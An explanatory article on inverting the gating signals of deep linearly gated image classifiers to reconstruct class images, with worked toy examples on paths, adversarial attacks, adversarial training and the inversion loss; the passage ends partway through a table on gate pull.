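# Reconstructing Class Images from a Network's Gating Signals, and What They Show about Brittleness

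## What are gating signals, and what does it mean to invert them?

Gating signals are the on/off states of the units inside a neural network. In a common kind of image classifier, each picture switches some units on and leaves the others off, and many of these states recur across pictures of the same class. Researchers can invert the signals by fixing the states typical of a class and searching for an image that produces them. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, did this for networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They concluded from the resulting images that ordinary training produces brittle representations of a class, which a small change to the input can turn into those of another class.

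### Layers, units and gates

An image classifier gives a picture one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The picture enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, 784 per image in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. These numbers pass through a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

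With nothing more than this, extra layers would be useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. So each unit applies one further rule. In a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the rule is to pass on the pre-activation if it is positive and to pass on zero otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, split this rule into a number and a switch. If $z$ is the pre-activation, the gate is

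$$G(z) = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \quad G(z) = 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the unit's output is $z \cdot G(z)$. The gates of all the units, listed in order, make up the network's gating pattern for that input. Mathematicians who study these networks usually call it the activation pattern. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as a string of zeros and ones with one entry per hidden unit, and differs only in counting a pre-activation of exactly zero as on.

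A toy network makes this concrete. Take a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and three units with pre-activations

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_3 = 2x_2 - x_1 - 0.3.$$

Let the score be twice the first unit's output, plus the second's, minus the third's. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Pre-activations | Gating pattern | Score |
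|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 | (0, 1, 1) | −0.7 |

The first two inputs have the same gating pattern. As long as the gates stay at (1, 1, 0), the third unit contributes nothing and the score is $2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, or $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$. This is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, and it gives the correct scores of 1.0 and 1.4. Under the pattern (0, 1, 1), the score is a different linear function, $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.7$. In a network of any depth, once the gates are fixed, every unit either passes on its weighted sum or drops out, so the whole network reduces to one weighted sum. All of the network's non-linearity comes from the gates switching. Each pattern that occurs occupies a region of the input space, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few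 Activation Patterns* (2019) states that every such region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two inputs in the region never leaves it.

There is some evidence that the gates hold much of what a network learns. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates from a trained network and trained new weights around them. This network classified 79.68% of the images correctly, against 80.32% for the ordinary network. With frozen gates from an untrained, random network, the figure was 67.09%. Learned gates account for nearly all of the 13-point gap between the ordinary network and the one with random gates. The experiment covers only one modest architecture and one data set, but it is a good reason to look for information about a class in the gates.

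### Inversion and its three targets

Inversion means finding an input that produces a given internal state of a network. The resulting image is called a reconstruction. The set of all inputs that produce the state is its preimage. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that a preimage can be empty, contain a single input or fill a whole region.

The toy network has examples of each. If the target is the exact list of unit outputs (0.4, 0.2, 0), then $x_1 - x_2$ must be 0.4 and $x_1 + x_2$ must be 1.2, so the only possible input is (0.8, 0.4). If the target is the gating pattern (1, 1, 0), any input inside a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 0.65) and roughly (0.57, 0.43) produces it. No input produces the pattern (0, 1, 0), because neither pixel can be brighter than 0.3 when the first and third gates are off, and the second gate is on only when the two pixels add up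 to more than 1.

A network with thousands of units is too large to solve by hand this way, so researchers search for an image step by step. They start from a blank or random image, measure how far the network's state is from the target, and compute how each pixel should change to bring it closer. They adjust the pixels slightly and repeat, keeping the trained weights fixed. The resulting image depends heavily on the target they choose.

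The idea is older than modern image classifiers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, trace it to early work by Linden and colleagues. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that maximise the activation of one chosen unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same kind of search to a class score, in a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Starting from an all-zero image $I$, they maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the class probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes.

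A year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used a full activation vector as the target. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, they fed a photograph $x_0$ to a network, recorded all the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ at some layer, and searched for an image $x$ that minimises $\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ penalises images unlike natural photographs. The result represents a single photograph, not a whole class as in Simonyan and colleagues' work. Rao and colleagues returned to classes, but their target was the gate states that most examples of a class share. They used deep linearly gated networks, in which a purely linear part of the network computes the gates. A gating pattern records the sign of each pre-activation but not its magnitude, so 0.01 and 10 both count as "on".

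In the toy network these choices lead to different pictures. The highest possible score is 2, at (1, 0), where the second pre-activation is exactly zero, so its gate is off. The highest-scoring image therefore lacks the gating pattern of the two class A examples in the table. Matching the full activations of (0.8, 0.4) recovers that input exactly. Matching only its gates can end anywhere in the triangle, depending on the starting image and how the search takes its steps, so a picture made from gates alone is only one of many possible results. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes the result of matching activations as a set of images that are equivalent for the network, and notes that the image a search returns depends strongly on its random start.

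### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The same kind of search can also make a network fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to a correctly classified image could make the network give a wrong answer, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and they do far more damage than random noise. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still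 defines it by a small distance between the original and the altered image.

A "small" change needs a limit, usually written $\varepsilon$. Most commonly, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that limits above 0.5 make no sense, because an attacker could then turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

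Mądry and colleagues' standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and works as follows:

1. Add a random change to the original image, within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
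4. Pull any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In the toy network, suppose the input starts at (0.8, 0.4), with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no random start. The first step gives (0.7, 0.5), with a score of 0.6. The second gives (0.6, 0.6), with a score of −0.1, and the input has crossed into class B. A third step would exceed the limit of $\varepsilon$, and the projection would return the input to (0.6, 0.6).

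Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training process. In place of the average loss on the original examples, it minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and biases, $x$ for an image with the correct label $y$, and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, with new attacks computed as the network changes. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, and the reasons for relying on it are empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended with very similar losses, and no outlier was much worse for the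 network. The researchers concede that isolated worse cases could still exist.

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack. The network with standard training classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. However, adversarial training needs a large enough network, since very small ones trained in the same way gave the same answer for every image.

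### Brittleness as a distance

A claim that a network is brittle can be tested only if brittleness is a quantity. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, supply one. For an image $x$ and a classifier whose answer is $k(x)$, they take the size of the smallest change $r$ that alters the answer:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad k(x + r) \neq k(x).$$

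They divide this by the size of the image, $\lVert x \rVert_2$, and average over a data set. A low average means a brittle classifier. One can equally well measure the largest change to any single pixel, which makes the result comparable with $\varepsilon$. For a claim about two particular classes, such as that a five easily becomes an eight, the distance from $x$ to the closest image that the network assigns to one *chosen* other class fits better. Szegedy and colleagues searched for such images.

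For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the smallest change needed to change the class is exactly $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_2$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary where $f$ is zero. The toy network can also be solved exactly. No change of up to 0.18 per pixel takes (0.8, 0.4) out of class A, but a change of 0.19, to (0.61, 0.59), does. The third gate switches on earlier, at a change of just over 0.1, while the class is still A. The inputs just before and just after the class changes have the same gating pattern, (1, 1, 1). So a gating pattern does not always determine the class, and a count of flipped gates cannot replace the distance.

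For real networks, the exact minimum generally can't be computed, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. A successful attack proves that the smallest change is no larger than the one it found, but a failed attack proves very little, so the estimate depends on the quality of the attack, sometimes heavily. For one small convolutional network on MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the average smallest change at 0.2 of the image's size using their own method, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. A cruder one-step method gave 1.0, making the same network look five times as robust. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), changes below 0.1 per pixel were also enough to fool a well-trained network of the same type on more than 90% of MNIST test images.

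Rao and colleagues judged brittleness differently, from a visual comparison of two synthetic images. In their network with standard training, the image reconstructed from the typical gates of the digit 5 looked as though it needed only a few changes to resemble the one for 8, and they took this as a sign of brittle representations. Brittleness can be measured as the distance from a real 5 to the nearest image that the network classifies as something else. Can comparing the reconstructed images reveal that distance?

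## Why use a network whose gates depend linearly on the input?

Rao and colleagues did not take their images from an ordinary ReLU network. In an ordinary network, only the first layer's gates each depend on a single weighted sum of the pixels. A gate in the second layer depends on first-layer outputs, and the ReLU rule may have set any of these to zero. Suppose two first-layer units compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs and subtracts 0.3. Its gate is on whenever the two pixels differ by more than 0.3, whichever is brighter. No single weighted sum of the pixels behaves like this, so one set of pixel weights cannot show what switches the gate on.

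A deep linearly gated network computes each gate, at any depth, from a single weighted sum of the pixels. It can still classify images well because it applies the gates in a separate network. The reason for this split is easiest to see if we break an ordinary network's output into paths.

### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at one pixel, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, showed that the output of a ReLU network is a sum with one term per path:

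$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{p} \big[\, x_{i(p)} \cdot A(x,p) \,\big] \cdot v(p).$$

Here $x_{i(p)}$ is the brightness of the pixel where path $p$ starts. $A(x,p)$ is the product of the gates along the path, so it is 1 if they are all on and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is the neural path feature, which changes from picture to picture. The neural path value, $v(p)$, is the product of the weights along the path and is the same for every picture. The formula leaves out biases, but giving each layer an extra unit whose output is always 1 restores them.

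Take a network with two pixels and two hidden layers of two units each. The pre-activations in the first layer are

$$a_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad a_2 = 2x_2 - x_1.$$

In the second layer, $b_1$ is the output of the first unit minus the output of the second, and $b_2$ is the output of the second minus twice the output of the first. The score is three times the output of $b_1$ plus twice the output of $b_2$. For the input (0.8, 0.5), the pre-activations are 0.3 and 0.2 in the first layer and 0.1 and −0.4 in the second. Only the gate of $b_2$ is off, and the score is $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. The eight paths give the same result:

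| Path | Path feature | Path value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to a_1 \to b_1$ | 0.8 | 1 · 1 · 3 = 3 | 2.4 |
| $x_2 \to a_1 \to b_1$ | 0.5 | −1 · 1 · 3 = −3 | −1.5 |
| $x_1 \to a_2 \to b_1$ | 0.8 | −1 · −1 · 3 = 3 | 2.4 |
| $x_2 \to a_2 \to b_1$ | 0.5 | 2 · −1 · 3 = −6 | −3.0 |
| $x_1 \to a_1 \to b_2$ | 0 | 1 · −2 · 2 = −4 | 0 |
| $x_2 \to a_1 \to b_2$ | 0 | −1 · −2 · 2 = 4 | 0 |
| $x_1 \to a_2 \to b_2$ | 0 | −1 · 1 · 2 = −2 | 0 |
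| $x_2 \to a_2 \to b_2$ | 0 | 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 | 0 |

If the two pixels trade places, the input is (0.5, 0.8) and only $a_2$ and $b_2$ are on. The last two paths in the table are now the only active ones, and the score is $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 4 = 2.2$. The path values are the same as before, but the new gates have selected a different part of the network.

Summing over paths is impractical for a real network. With 784 pixels and four hidden layers of 128 units, there are about 210 billion paths, and the usual layer-by-layer calculation produces the same sum with far less computation. The formula is useful because it separates the gates and the weights into two factors, which suggests an experiment where the two are learned separately.

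### How much of the class is in the gates?

For this experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built a deep gated network, which consists of two networks with the same layout but separate weights. The feature network is an ordinary ReLU network that takes the picture as input and supplies the gates. The value network produces the score. Its units have no on/off rule of their own, so each one multiplies its weighted sum by the gate of the matching unit in the feature network.

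The frozen-gates experiment on CIFAR-10 used this set-up. Learned gates nearly matched the ordinary network, while random gates fell about 13 points short of it. A method equivalent to training an infinitely wide version of the network, whose features do not change during training, reaches 77.43%, a figure Lakshminarayanan and Singh repeat in their 2021 paper. That is about ten points above random gates and two below learned ones. Gates frozen early in training also did worse than the infinitely wide network, while gates frozen late did better. So the gates improve during training, and a new set of weights can make use of the improvement.

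Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. This slightly overstates their results. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, a value network with untrained gates can get most of the way from there to full accuracy. The value network also received the image itself, which could have provided some of its information about the class.

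A later paper, *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022), dealt with the second problem by giving the value network a constant input, with a 1 in place of every pixel, so that its only information about the picture came from the gates. Accuracy hardly changed. A four-layer convolutional network scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10 with either input, and VGG-16, a standard 16-layer architecture, scored 93.5% with the picture and 93.4% with ones. The ordinary versions of these networks scored 80.4% and 93.6%, so the gates alone are enough for a value network to identify the class almost as well as an ordinary network does.

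They then shuffled the layers as well, applying the gates computed for one layer to a different layer of the value network. The four-layer network has 24 possible orders. Averaged over the 23 unnatural ones, with a constant input, accuracy was 79.3%. Their explanation comes from a theorem about very wide networks with fixed gates. In such a network, what the value network learns depends on two pictures $x$ and $x'$ only through the similarity of their pixels and the number of active paths they share, which for a fully connected network is

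$$\prod_{l} \langle G_l(x), G_l(x') \rangle .$$

Here $G_l(x)$ is the list of gates in layer $l$, and each factor is the number of gates that are on for both pictures. Shuffling the layers doesn't change the product, because it only reorders the factors. In the example above, the inputs (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) share one active gate in the first layer and none in the second, so they share $1 \times 0 = 0$ paths.

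Lakshminarayanan and colleagues inferred that looking for meaningful pictures in the value network's layers is pointless, and that anyone who wants to interpret the model should look at the gates. The shuffling result is good evidence that the value network doesn't need a sequence of increasingly sophisticated features. But every shuffled network was trained in its shuffled order, so an unshuffled network might still learn such a sequence.

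There is a further gap between these results and an image of a class. The accuracy figures show that a picture's full gating pattern identifies its class, but these experiments did not measure how much of that information survives in the dominant gating pattern, the list of gates that most examples of a class share. A path feature depends on several gates being on together, whereas the dominant pattern records each gate separately. For example, two gates could always be in the same state for pictures of one class and always in opposite states for pictures of another, while each gate is on half the time in both classes. The pair would distinguish the classes perfectly, but neither gate would have a typical state, so the dominant pattern would leave both undetermined.

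### Linear gates and effective filters

In a deep gated network, the feature network is still a ReLU network, and its deeper gates are as hard to read as ever. The deep linearly gated network removes the ReLUs from it. The feature network then only ever takes weighted sums of weighted sums, and all its layers up to layer $l$ collapse into one. Leaving biases aside,

$$E_l = W_l W_{l-1} \cdots W_1,$$

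where $W_l$ is the table of weights in layer $l$. Each row of $E_l$ is the effective filter of one gate, with one weight per pixel, and can be displayed as an image. The gate is on when the pixels, weighted by the filter, add up to more than zero (or, with biases, when the sum plus a constant does). Rao and colleagues merged the layers in this way for their fully connected networks.

With the weights of the two-layer example, a linear feature network has $b_1 = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ and $b_2 = -3x_1 + 4x_2$, so the effective filters are (2, −3) and (−3, 4). An effective filter also makes it easy to calculate how much an attacker must change the image to flip a gate. The formula for the distance to a linear classifier's boundary applies to each gate, with the effective filter as the weights. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, as in most attacks on MNIST, this distance is the size of the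 pre-activation divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the gate of $b_1$ at (0.8, 0.5) it is $0.1 / 5 = 0.02$, and the input (0.78, 0.52) lies exactly on the switching point. This formula doesn't hold for the deeper gates of a ReLU network, because other gates can switch as the input changes.

Rao and colleagues reconstructed images from convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer and the same weights apply at every position. They used four layers with 3 × 3 patches. Each layer extends the part of the image that a gate depends on by one pixel on every side, so a gate in the fourth layer depends on at most 9 × 9 pixels of a 28 × 28 image. Since no gate responds to a whole digit, any digit in a reconstruction has to come from many gates that each constrain a small part of the image.

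A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 gives the training procedure no information on how to change the feature network's weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve, $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, where $z$ is the pre-activation and $\beta$ is 10. A pre-activation of 1 still gives a gate of almost exactly 1, but a pre-activation of 0.1 gives only 0.73. Rao and colleagues used the same curve with a high $\beta$ to approximate a jump.

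### What linear gates cost in accuracy

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared several versions of VGG-16 and of ResNet-110 (110 layers) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely linear network | 37.8 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
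| Deep linearly gated network | 87.0 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| The same with max-pooling | 92.1 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 93.6 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 72.7 |

A linear network classifies very badly by itself but does well when it only has to supply gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) report that the linearly gated network recovers more than 83.5% of the performance of the best ordinary networks, measured as a ratio of accuracies. The gap looks larger when measured by error rate, which doubles from 6.4% to 13.0% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, recovers much of the difference, but it is not linear, so each gate no longer has a single effective filter.

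Linear gates reduce accuracy only slightly on easier data and in smaller networks. Rao and colleagues' fully connected network with standard training classified 97.7% of MNIST test images correctly, against 98.5% for the ReLU network with the same number and width of hidden layers in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests. The linear gates therefore made the MNIST network easier to study with little loss of accuracy, but the loss is larger in large networks trained on photographs.

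"DLGN" is the usual abbreviation for the deep linearly gated network, but it now also stands for differentiable logic gate networks. Those are unrelated networks whose units learn to perform logical operations such as AND and XOR. The *gated deep linear network* in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) has a similar name, but its gates are specified with each training example, not computed from the image by a feature network.

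### Features as intersections of half-spaces

A weighted sum splits the space of all images into two half-spaces, one where the gate is on and one where it is off. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses this to describe what a path in a linearly gated network detects. A path is active only when all its gates are on, so its active region is the overlap of several half-spaces, one per hidden layer. In the two-pixel example, the path through $a_2$ and $b_1$ is active when $2x_2 > x_1$ and $2x_1 > 3x_2$, which means the first pixel is between 1.5 and 2 times as bright as the second.

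In a linearly gated network, the region where a path is active is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is always convex and in one piece. Yadav and colleagues describe a ReLU network with a single input number where one path is active from 0.5 to 1.5 and again from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between. In another of their examples, an arbitrarily small change to a weight shrinks a path's active region from half of the plane to a quarter. The images that match a whole gating pattern in a linearly gated network also form an intersection of half-spaces, but with one half-space for every gate that the pattern fixes.

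Yadav and colleagues then asked where training puts these regions. They trained small networks to predict a number from a position on a circle, with a target that varied slowly along the top half and quickly along the bottom half. In both the ReLU network and the linearly gated one, many more paths became active on the top half, where the task was easier. A linearly gated network with random frozen gates needed more than 2,000 passes through the data to learn the task, compared with about 200 for the other two. They also scrambled the labels of five of the ten classes in Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and again found more active paths for the easier classes, whose labels were intact.

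Images made from gates should be interpreted with caution, because the gates that a class switches on seem to depend partly on how hard the class is to learn, as well as on what its members look like. Yadav and colleagues also treat the linearly gated network as a faithful stand-in for a ReLU network, because the two have similar accuracy on small data sets and their active paths develop in similar ways. In a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were close, at 73.2% for the linearly gated network and 72.17% for the ReLU network. But with the larger ResNet architectures, their linearly gated networks scored about five points lower than the ReLU networks, and they only hypothesize that ReLU networks learn features in the same way.

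### Are the gates an attacker's only route?

Rao and colleagues had another reason for choosing this architecture. They describe the feature network as "the only medium through which an adversary can attack the model", because the value network can access the image only through the gates. If they are right, everything that makes the classifier easy to fool must show up in the gates, so that is the right place to look for it. Whether they are right depends on what the value network receives as its input.

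If it receives a constant input, the claim holds, because the pixel drops out of the path formula, leaving $\sum_p A(x,p)\, v(p)$, and the score can change only if a gate changes. With the weights of the two-layer example and ones in place of the pixels, the score is −3 for every image with the gating pattern of (0.8, 0.5), and 2 for every image with the pattern of (0.5, 0.8). Smooth gates weaken this slightly, since an attacker can shift the score by moving a gate from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, without flipping it, but the attack still has to change the gates' values.

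The claim is false if the value network receives the image. Every term of the sum then contains a pixel value, so an attacker who changes the pixels changes the score even when no gate changes. This can happen in the three-unit network introduced with the definition of gates. That network has only one hidden layer, so its gates are already linear in the pixels, and it is identical to a linearly gated network with the same weights whose value network receives the image. The distance calculation showed that its answer can change from class A to class B while every gate stays the same.

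Both versions are called deep linearly gated networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the network with a constant input, while Yadav and colleagues define it with the image as input and call the constant-input version "piecewise constant". Rao and colleagues don't specify in their text which input their value network received. They cite the 2022 design, and their remark that the value network has access only to the gates fits a constant input. But their equations don't fit one, because they define the path feature as the product of the input and the gates. When they write out the score of an attacked image, the attacker's change $\delta$ appears both inside the gates and in the pixel value that multiplies them.

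The two versions classify ordinary images about equally well, but that doesn't tell us how much this difference matters, because networks with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. If Rao and colleagues did feed the image to the value network, an attack could also work through that input, which an image reconstructed from the gates leaves out. A network could then have very stable gates and still be brittle. One could measure this effect by holding the gates at their values for the original image, letting the attack change only the value network's input, and counting how often the class still changes.

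## How is an image computed from a class's gating pattern?

Rao and colleagues compute an image for a class in two stages. They first count how often each gate is on across the class's examples, which gives each gate a target. Then they search for an image that meets these targets.

### From examples to targets

Let $f_i$ be the share of the class's examples for which gate $i$ is on. The target for that gate is

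$$t_i = +1 \text{ if } f_i > \lambda, \qquad t_i = -1 \text{ if } 1 - f_i > \lambda,$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. A gate that is on for 95% of the examples gets the target +1, and one that is on for 3% gets −1. A gate that is on for 60% of them meets neither condition, and the definition gives it no value at all. The search needs a number for every gate, and the obvious choice is 0. Rao and colleagues probably meant this, since a later pair of formulas in their paper produces targets of 0 explicitly.

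*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same counting rule for a different purpose, to try to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input that shares a pattern. In its small illustration, six units have the pattern (+, −, −, +, −, +) for eight of ten examples, and the other two examples differ only in having the second unit on. The class pattern is (+, \*, −, +, −, +), where the star means that the unit can be on or off. *NNrepair* (2021) also uses patterns that fix some units and ignore the rest.

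The threshold has to be above one half, or the same gate could qualify as both on and off. Above that, a lower threshold fixes more gates, and each additional gate rules out some images. With a threshold of 100%, Geng and colleagues found that 967 of the 980 zeros in the MNIST test set followed the whole pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. At 90%, only 111 of the zeros followed the whole pattern, and no images of other digits did. Each gate's state in the pattern is typical of the class, but an image that matches all of them at once is unusual. Whether any image can meet a given list of targets is a separate question.

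### The loss and the steps

The search needs to know which way to change each pixel. As in training, a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 is no help, since its derivative is zero, as *Deep Gated Networks* (2020) points out. Rao and colleagues therefore use the pre-activations $z_i$, which change smoothly with the pixels, and minimise

$$L(x) = \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + \exp(-t_i \tanh(z_i(x)))\big).$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same scale as the targets. If a gate's target is +1, the gate adds about 0.31 to the loss when its pre-activation is large and positive, and about 1.31 when its pre-activation is large and negative. If the target is 0, the exponent is zero and the gate adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever its pre-activation, so an undetermined gate has no influence on the image.

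The loss depends on how firmly each gate is right or wrong, not just on how many are wrong. With ten target gates, an image that has nine firmly right and one firmly wrong gets a loss of about 4.1, while an image that has all ten just barely right gets about 6.9. Minimising this loss therefore favours the first image, even though only the second matches the whole pattern.

The search itself runs as follows:

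1. Start from a blank image, with every pixel at 0.
2. Pass the image through the feature network and record all the pre-activations.
3. Compute, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha = 0.1$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has taken 50 steps.

Each step is $x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))$, where $\nabla L$ lists the derivative of the loss for every pixel. Projected gradient descent takes the same kind of step, but the inversion has no limit $\varepsilon$. Rao and colleagues also do not mention clipping, which would reset any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Because the step uses only the sign of each derivative, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, which can add visible noise.

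### An example with two pixels

Take ten pictures of one class. The second pixel is black in all of them, and the first is brighter than 0.5 in six and dimmer, though never quite black, in the other four. The network has three gates, with pre-activations

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2, \qquad z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5.$$

The first gate is on in all ten pictures, the second in none and the third in six, so the targets are (+1, −1, 0). On the blank image, brightening the first pixel lowers the loss and brightening the second raises it. The first step therefore gives (0.1, −0.1), and every later step moves in the same direction.

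| Steps taken | Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | Pre-activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, −0.5 | 2.08 |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 | 1.98 |
| 10 | (1, −1) | 1, −1, −0.5 | 1.46 |
| 50 | (5, −5) | 5, −5, −0.5 | 1.32 |

Both determined gates are correct after one step. The other 49 steps change no gates but keep lowering the loss, because the loss falls as a pre-activation moves further from zero, even when its gate is already correct. The final image has one pixel five times as bright as white and another far darker than black.

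If the search clipped the pixels after every step, it would reach (1, 0) at the tenth step and stay there. The third gate is on at (1, 0) but off at (5, −5). Both images meet the targets, so clipping can change the result even where the class's pattern favors neither on nor off.

An unclipped image also has to be brought back into range before it can be displayed. One can set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, or rescale the whole image so that the lowest value is black and the highest is white. A pixel that never moved from 0 comes out black with the first method, but mid-grey with the second if the image's values range from −5 to 5.

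### The first step adds up the filters

In a network with linear gates, the first image has a simple formula. The derivative of one term of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

$$-t_i \, p_i, \qquad \text{where} \quad p_i = \frac{1 - \tanh^2 z_i}{1 + \exp(t_i \tanh z_i)}.$$

The number $p_i$ is never negative and can be thought of as the strength of the gate's pull on the image. Each pre-activation changes with the pixels at fixed rates, given by the gate's effective filter $w_i$, so the derivative for the whole image is

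$$\nabla L = -\sum_i t_i \, p_i \, w_i .$$

Suppose that the network has no biases. On a blank image every pre-activation is then zero, every $p_i$ is exactly one half, and the first step gives

$$x = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i t_i w_i\Big).$$

One can compute this image without a search by adding the filters of the gates with target +1, subtracting the filters of those with target −1, and keeping only the signs of the result. In the two-pixel example, this is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which gives (0.1, −0.1). The third gate has a bias, but it doesn't contribute to the sum because its target is 0.

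Biases only make the filters' weights unequal in the first sum. Later steps also use a weighted sum of the same filters, but the weights change with the pre-activations. So the finished image consists entirely of effective filters, and the class's pictures affect it only through the targets. Two classes with the same targets would get the same image, even if their pictures looked very different.

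The formula is also sensitive to the size of the filters. Multiplying a filter and its bias by ten never changes the state of its gate, but if there are no biases, it makes the filter count ten times as much in the first sum. The filters of deeper gates are products of several tables of weights, so their sizes can differ greatly from layer to layer, and one layer could dominate the image simply because its filters contain larger numbers.

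### Badly wrong gates hardly pull

With tanh in the loss, the gates furthest from their targets have almost no influence on the next step. The table compares the pull $p$ of a gate with target +1 with the pull it would have if the loss used the pre-activation directly.

| Pre-activation | State of the gate | Pull with tanh | Pull without tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | wrong | 0.0001 | 0.993 |
| −3 | wrong | 0.007 | 0.953 |
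| −1 | wrong | 0.286 | 0.731 |
| 0 | at the switching point | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | right | 0.134 | 0.269 |
| 3 | right | 0.003 | 0.047 |

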